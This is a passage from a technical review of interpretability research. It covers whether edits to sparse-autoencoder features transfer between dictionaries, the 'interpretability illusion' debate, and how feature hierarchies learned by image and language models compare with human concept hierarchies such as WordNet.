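| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 1,790 (70%) |

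None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, so the passes are not accidental. But at DINOv2 layer 6, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7, and 208 of them still failed.

The same comparison at the edited layer, before the later layers run, shows why 0.7 is too low. There, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' strengths across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The lowest possible value is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, when $r = c\rho$. For the error to be 0.25 or less, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. With $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two features are active on exactly the same patches. This cheaper calculation gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560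 pairs in each setting.

Li also tried replacing the original feature with several features from the other SAE. When Li added features one at a time, up to a total of eight, almost exactly as many pairs passed as with the single match. Slightly more pairs passed with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE (345, 1,104 and 1,852), but the weighted sum almost never helped where the single match was poor.

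This limits how useful a shared subspace is for editing. Even if another SAE spans the same directions, its features may be active on different patches, and fixed weights can't correct that. However, Li always started from a single feature. In the ring example, no feature has a counterpart in the other SAE, but ablating all three directions removes the same position in either SAE. The useful test for a group is to select it again in the other SAE, using the same examples, and compare how the two joint edits change the final output.

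### An edit that works by an unusual route

An edit can pass all these tests and still be misleading about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an argument by Makelov and colleagues that editing a subspace can activate a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. In such cases, the edited direction has one component that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but is normally inactive.

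A small example shows how this works. Suppose an activation has the form $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. On ordinary inputs the second number is always 0, so the model gets its answer from the third. Take an input with $x = 1$, and replace its component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with the one from an input with $x = -1$:

$$(1,0,1) + (-1,-1,0) = (0,-1,1).$$

The output is now $2\times(-1) + 1 = -1$, the same as for the other input. But the third number, which the model normally uses, hasn't changed. The edit took the concept's value from the first number, which has no effect on the output, and used it to change the second, which does.

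Testing each number separately exposes the problem. Replacing only the first has no effect because the output ignores it, and replacing only the second has no effect because it is 0 for both inputs. Editing along the full direction also produces an activation unlike any ordinary one, since its second number is not 0.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive explanations, including some that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. The example above proves that such an edit is possible, but it can't show how often real edits work this way.

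An unusual route may be good enough for someone who only wants a different answer, as long as the edit keeps working on new prompts. But for someone who wants to remove a concept, an edit that works this way is incomplete. In the example, the third number is still 1, so any other part of the model that uses it will behave as if nobody had made the edit.

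## Comparing feature groups with human concept hierarchies

People usually specify an edit by starting from a human category. Someone who wants to remove "animal" collects sentences about dogs, horses and herring because people group these together. A language model might have one feature for all of them, or it might represent pets, farm animals and seafood separately. In the second case, a group based on the human category would combine features that the model uses for different purposes. One way to find out which case applies is to compare a dictionary's features with human concept hierarchies.

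### Levels and links in human hierarchies

Most things have a broad name, an everyday name and a narrow name, such as fruit, apple and Granny Smith. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch called these the superordinate, basic and subordinate levels. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen, 2020) describes her experiments from the 1970s, in which people did best at the basic level. They answered "Is this a chair?" faster than "Is this furniture?", and they called a picture an apple rather than a golden delicious. They also listed many more properties for "car" than for "vehicle", but only a few more for "sports car" than for "car".

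WordNet, a much larger hierarchy, sorts 155,000 English words into 117,000 sets of synonyms and connects these sets with is-a links. A concept can have more than one parent. The number of links between a concept and the top is a poor guide to how specific it is, because the basic level lies at different depths in different branches. The basic level also varies between people, since experts can use subordinate categories in their own field as quickly as basic ones.

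WordNet records part-of links separately from is-a links, and for editing the difference matters:

| Relation | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is-a | A dachshund is a dog | Every dachshund is a dog |
| Part-of | A paw is part of a dog | A paw may belong to a cat or a bear |
| Association | Dogs wear leads | A lead may be lying in a shop |

Removing the concept "dog" should affect what the model writes about dachshunds, but it shouldn't stop the model from writing about a bear's paws. Co-activation alone can't distinguish a kind of dog from a part of a dog. If nearly all the paws in a collection of text belong to dogs, the paw feature will look like a narrower version of the dog feature.

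### Comparing features with a tree

A basic comparison has three steps:

1. For each concept in the human hierarchy, find the feature whose activity best matches labeled examples of it.
2. For each is-a link, calculate the share of the child feature's active inputs on which the parent feature is also active.
3. Shuffle the tree, for instance by putting "dog" under "vehicle", and repeat the calculation.

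Suppose the animal feature is active on 95% of the tokens that activate the dog feature. If the animal feature is active on 2% of all tokens, that is 47.5 times the rate expected by chance. If it is active on 90% of all tokens, 95% is barely above chance, and the shuffled tree will score nearly as well.

A low score is also hard to interpret. In the earlier dictionary B, the animal feature was never active on dogs because the dog feature had absorbed the animal direction. The link between the two features would score zero even though the activations contained the hierarchy.

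### What sparse autoencoders learn from images

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six types of SAE on activations from three models that process images: CLIP, which learned from images with captions, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Each SAE had about 6,144 features, and the researchers kept the 64 strongest on each input. They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with five designs that impose some structure:

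- a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, like the one described earlier;
- a Matryoshka SAE with nested limits on the number of active features;
- EWG-SAE, which divides the features into groups with different sparsity penalties;
- MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit;
- H-SAE, which gives each of 361 top-level features its own set of 16 narrower ones.

Only H-SAE comes with a hierarchy. For the other methods, the researchers linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by how strongly the child was active. They removed very rare features, small isolated groups and parents with implausibly many children. For CLIP and DINOv2, they built the hierarchies on 500,000 images and scored them on another 500,000.

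Their links are broader than is-a links. For example, "tennis racket" counts as a child of "tennis" because a racket is a more specific aspect of tennis.

#### Seven measures

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Coherence | How similar the images that activate a feature are |
| Abstractness | The share of links on which the parent's images are more varied than the child's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the images for a parent's children are |
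| Implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Correlation | Whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child |

The last measure can detect a problem the others miss. Suppose a dog feature has strengths of 1, 2 and 3 on three images, and the animal feature has strengths of 6, 5 and 4. Implication and dominance are perfect because the animal feature is active on every image and always stronger. But it weakens as the dog feature strengthens, so their rank correlation is −1. Ablating the animal feature would therefore remove the least from the image where the dog feature is strongest.

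Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption and describe it as newly identified. It closely resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues produced on artificial data. Grandien and colleagues add evidence that it is common in SAEs trained on real images.

#### Mostly two levels

The hierarchies for CLIP differed greatly in size. These figures are averages over three training runs:

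| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity limits | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MP-SAE probably produced no hierarchy because matching pursuit makes similar features less likely to be active together.

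The ordinary TopK SAE did fairly well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so its features could form sensible groups. But parents and children had inconsistent strengths, and a parent was often active without any of its children. EWG-SAE was no better. Both Matryoshka designs improved how parents and children were active together, but the one with nested dictionary sizes had mostly broad features, and its parents were not clearly broader than their children.

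The H-SAE results show that building parent-child links into a dictionary does not make those links meaningful. Parent and child features were reliably active together, as designed. Yet the images for child features were nearly always more varied than those for their parents, often because the child had no clear meaning. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no obvious connection to either.

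Soft absorption occurred in every type of SAE that produced a hierarchy. The average correlation between parent and child strength was positive, but each type had many parents whose strength fell as their children's rose. The general pattern was similar across all three image models.

Nested activity limits produced the deepest hierarchy, but even there, breadth differed clearly only between the first and second levels. Some of the lower levels may consist of near duplicates. About 1,700 of the hierarchy's CLIP features were each active together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one.

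#### Birds, angels and billiards

The examples include both sensible and strange categories. One hierarchy grouped several kinds of birds, with roosters and hens under chickens. It also included angels, presumably because of their wings, and put eggs under chickens, although an egg is not a kind of chicken. Another had a "pool" feature whose children covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captions, so these were probably grouped because they share the word. Ablating the whole group to remove swimming pools would also affect billiard tables.

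To check the measures, the researchers applied three of them to the human-made hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. Parent categories had more varied images than their children on 94% of links. This confirms that the abstractness measure works on a real hierarchy, but it would also accept an invented category of dogs and tractors, whose images are more varied than those of dogs alone. Sibling similarity should rule out that category, but it depends on which images the model represents as similar, so "pool" could still pass.

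The 90% rule also guarantees high implication scores, so the other measures are more informative. Grandien and colleagues did not edit any features, so their results don't show whether a group with better scores gives a better edit.

### Links that predict without being is-a

Research on language models gives a similar reason for caution about treating containment as an is-a relation. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on seven snapshots from the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, they found a core of 51 features that kept responding to much the same tokens in at least four of the last six snapshots.

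They then linked broad features to narrower ones in other layers. They linked two features only if enough of the tokens that activated the narrower one also activated the broader one, and the two were active together more than twice as often as expected by chance. By the end of training, links from the core reached 64% of all active features.

The researchers classed 99.6% of the 916 links in the core's hierarchy, and 95.2% of the 3,409 other links, as predictive rather than taxonomic. In a predictive link, the broader feature indicates a context in which the narrower one tends to be active, but the narrower feature is not a kind of the broader one.

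These percentages depend on an unusual definition of "taxonomic". A link counted as taxonomic if the two features shared at least half of the eight tokens that activated them most strongly, so two copies of the same feature would qualify. An animal feature with top tokens such as "animal" and "creature" might share none with a dog feature that responds to "dog" and "puppy". Their link would then count as predictive, although every dog is an animal.

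The study also included only features that were active on at least 0.5% of tokens. Few features for particular animals would be that common, so the hierarchy was unlikely to contain links like "animal" to "dog". The 99.6% figure therefore does not estimate how rarely language models represent is-a relations.

The examples are more convincing. One core feature activated on words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "Despite". The features below it included ones for hashtags, text between slashes and paragraph boundaries. Stecher and colleagues judged only three of the broad features below it to be genuine specializations. Treating everything under that core feature as one concept would produce a very mixed group.

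They also found that the model depended more on core features without clear labels. Ablating the 32 core features with reasonably confident labels raised the prediction loss by only 0.001 nats (a unit of information). Ablating the other 19, many of which responded to fragments of characters, raised it by 0.91 nats, though the confidence interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55). A hierarchy limited to features people can name may therefore omit some that strongly affect the model's predictions.

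### Neurons shared by broad and narrow concepts

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result by studying the model's own neurons. They adapted a method from steering research to find "expert" neurons for each concept. They tested how well each neuron's activity separated 400 sentences about the concept from 1,000 about other concepts. A neuron counted as an expert if its average precision, a measure of how well it ranked sentences about the concept above the others, was over 0.5.

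They compared ten broad concepts with four narrower ones each. They made these lists by hand, because they considered many of WordNet's is-a relations unintuitive. For "animal", the narrower concepts were dog, cat, horse and cheetah. The researchers found the neurons that were experts for all four, then calculated the share that were also experts for "animal":

$$\frac{|E(\text{animal}) \cap E(\text{dog}) \cap E(\text{cat}) \cap E(\text{horse}) \cap E(\text{cheetah})|}{|E(\text{dog}) \cap E(\text{cat}) \cap E(\text{horse}) \cap E(\text{cheetah})|},$$

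where $E$ is the set of experts for a concept. They also used two kinds of shuffled hierarchy. One gave the broad concept four random narrower ones, such as jacket, liver, doctor and red. The other gave it a complete set from another category, such as four items of clothing. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Broad concept | Real hierarchy | Random narrower concepts | Set from another category |
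|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 32.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Animal | 42.5% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Color | 54.4% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Vehicle | 73.6% | 6.1% | 14.6% |
| Sport | 75.8% | 9.2% | 12.7% |

The real hierarchies did far better in all ten cases, and smaller Pythia models showed a similar pattern. The second control is especially useful because items of clothing also have a lot in common with one another, so similarity among the narrower concepts alone can't explain the overlap with "animal".

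Overlap between neurons also correlated with human judgments of similarity. Across 1,000 pairs of words, the rank correlation was 0.79 for the largest model, close to the 0.84 agreement between people. The correlation was only 0.25 for the cosine similarity of single-word embeddings.

Only 42.5% of the neurons shared by dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs were experts for "animal", so an edit to the "animal" neurons would leave more than half of the shared neurons unchanged. Pairs of narrow concepts, such as dog and cat, also tended to have more neurons in common than either had with the broad concept. Some of the overlap may come from the example sentences, since those about animals probably often mention dogs.

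Fedzechkina and colleagues considered activating or ablating the shared neurons, but decided against it because the results depended on how many neurons they chose. The study is therefore good evidence that human categories are visible in the model's activity, but not that the shared neurons are the right group to edit.

### The step from parent to child

A third approach looks for the hierarchy in the geometry of the concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent each concept as a vector and argue that making a concept more specific should not change the broader one. The step from parent to child should therefore be at right angles to the parent:

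$$(v_{\text{child}} - v_{\text{parent}})^\top v_{\text{parent}} = 0.$$

In the earlier toy example, the vector for animal is $(1,0,0)$ and the vector for dog is $(1,1,0)$. The difference between them is $(0,1,0)$, which satisfies the condition. Removing that difference from an activation would remove what is specific to dogs and leave "animal" unchanged, so the edit would affect only one level of the hierarchy.

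The theory also predicts that categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The simplest kind is a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. The researchers tested their predictions on Gemma and Llama 3 with hundreds of WordNet concepts and reported that the geometry matched.

#### The same geometry for arbitrary categories

An early response, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reported that this kind of orthogonality appears practically everywhere. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* develops the objection, reporting that random sets of concepts also formed simplices. Random vectors, rescaled by whitening, did the same when they replaced the trained vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The paper concludes that the original results are "trivially true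 in high-dimensional spaces".

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Take four unrelated words, such as "tractor", "herring", "Tuesday" and "justice", and give them vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors come close to this. Let the "parent" be the average of all four, and the "child" the average of the first two:

$$v_{\text{parent}} = (\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14), \qquad v_{\text{child}} = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0).$$

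The step from parent to child is $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$, and its inner product with the parent is zero. This orthogonality condition holds only because the parent's list of words contains the child's.

The choice of control therefore matters. If the child were the average of two words from outside the list, the cosine similarity between the step and the parent would be −0.58. Compared with random pairs like this, even this nonsense hierarchy would look real. A fairer control uses nested lists of random words.

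An arbitrary category would pass the same test, so the right angle is not evidence that "animal" is a category for the model. Language models may still have an "animal" concept, and removing the step from animal to dog may still work.

#### A dictionary built from WordNet

Instead of looking for a hierarchy in a trained dictionary, one can build the dictionary from the hierarchy. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, did this with CLIP's vectors for images and the WordNet hierarchy for ImageNet. Apart from the top-level concepts, each direction in the dictionary is the step from a concept to one of its children. A cat's vector is then

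$$v_{\text{cat}} = v_{\text{animal}} + (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) + (v_{\text{cat}} - v_{\text{mammal}}).$$

To describe a new image, the method starts at the top of the tree and considers only the children of the concept it has just reached. It keeps several paths in case an early choice was wrong. Ordinary matching pursuit isn't restricted to child concepts, so it might describe the same image as both an animal and a vehicle.

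Across ImageNet and two smaller data sets, the method recovered the correct path more accurately than the other interpretable methods tested. It also classified images more accurately than those methods when there were few images per class.

However, the sum above would be exact for any tree, because the intermediate terms cancel. A tree that put cats under vehicles would rebuild the cat vector just as well, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the tree is right.

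Nguyen and colleagues also tested the right-angle condition and found that the steps from parent to child were close to orthogonal to the parent, while random pairings were not. But they had calculated each parent's vector as the average of its children's vectors. The steps from an average to its members always sum to zero, so their inner products with the average also sum to zero, even if the members are as unrelated as dogs and tractors. This is the same problem as with the four unrelated words.

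Their other geometric test is better evidence. Most branches of the tree formed tight clusters that were separate from other branches, which is unlikely for randomly selected classes. This suggests that many WordNet categories are a reasonable starting point for grouping features in CLIP. The experiments classified images but did not edit them, so they don't show whether removing the step from mammal to cat would make a model treat a cat as some other mammal.

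### Differences at the subordinate level

People and models may also disagree about which narrow concepts belong to a category. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to name types of 187 basic-level concepts, such as dog, fir and pasta, and gave the same task to eight open models, two of which also process images.

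The researchers compared the five examples that came most readily to people with the five that came most readily to each model. The best model, Mistral's NeMo 12B, matched people on only 24% of the examples. For dogs, both lists included German shepherds, golden retrievers and labradors, but the model's other two were beagles and huskies, while people's were dachshunds and chihuahuas.

Such a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because people produced up to 31 common examples for one concept and a model could easily name five other real ones. But some answers were wrong in ways that matter for grouping features. Some models gave the calf as a type of leg, which confuses a part with a type. One listed acacia, eucalyptus and maple as types of fir, although these belong at the same level as fir in the hierarchy. Models also made up varieties with names that imitated real ones.

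In another test, the models saw up to ten examples that people had given and had to choose the category:

| Category to choose | Number of options | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic level, such as fir | 187 | 84–98% |
| Superordinate level, such as plant | 12 | 38–64% |

The models did much worse at the superordinate level, despite having far fewer options. This is partly because many Italian names contain the basic-level word. The Italian for "Christmas tree", for example, literally means "Christmas fir".

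These results come from text written by fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, and they don't measure which features the models use. They still suggest that the first examples that come to mind are a weak basis for a specification. A group of features chosen using labradors and dachshunds as examples may miss a feature for huskies, so the examples should also include kinds people rarely think of.

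### When a human category is a safe guide

A human category is useful for collecting examples and candidate features, but it may not be the right boundary for the feature group, because the model may treat members of the category differently. One can test this by selecting features using some members and checking whether the edit also works on the others.

Suppose someone chooses a group for "animal" using only dogs, cats and horses, then asks the model whether various other things are animals. These results are invented:

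| Held-out animal | Classified as an animal before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 98% | 6% |
| Sparrow | 97% | 14% |
| Herring | 94% | 71% |
| Wasp | 93% | 85% |

The group works for cows and sparrows, but the model seems to rely on other features for herring and wasps. The next step is to find those features and check what else they do. If the herring feature mainly represents food, editing it with the group might damage the model's handling of recipes. It would then be better to remove only the animal part of that feature, or to keep two groups and choose the one that suits the edit.

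A shuffled category, such as dogs, tractors and oak trees, is a useful control here too. The same procedure can choose a feature group for it, and the edit can be the same size. If that edit also stops the model from calling a cow an animal, the result for the real category is weak evidence about that category.

Human categories should be the safest guide to which features to edit together when every link in the hierarchy is an "is-a" link and all the features change the target output in the same direction. The separate features for Monday, Tuesday and the other weekdays are a good example. Basic-level categories are probably easier to edit than superordinate ones, because people write about them more directly and the models in the Italian study identified them more reliably, but no experiment here compares edits at the two levels.

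A category is a riskier guide to which features to edit together when its name has several meanings, as with "pool", or when it includes parts and associated things, such as eggs and leads. A category can also combine features with different roles. In the Dallas example, an edit that changes the state should treat the "Texas" and "say Texas" features separately, even though people would put them under one heading.

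Human categories can also be too narrow. A search guided by the category "starts with S" would miss the feature for "short", which had absorbed part of that concept. Finding such features requires testing which ones change the output, whether or not they fit the human hierarchy.
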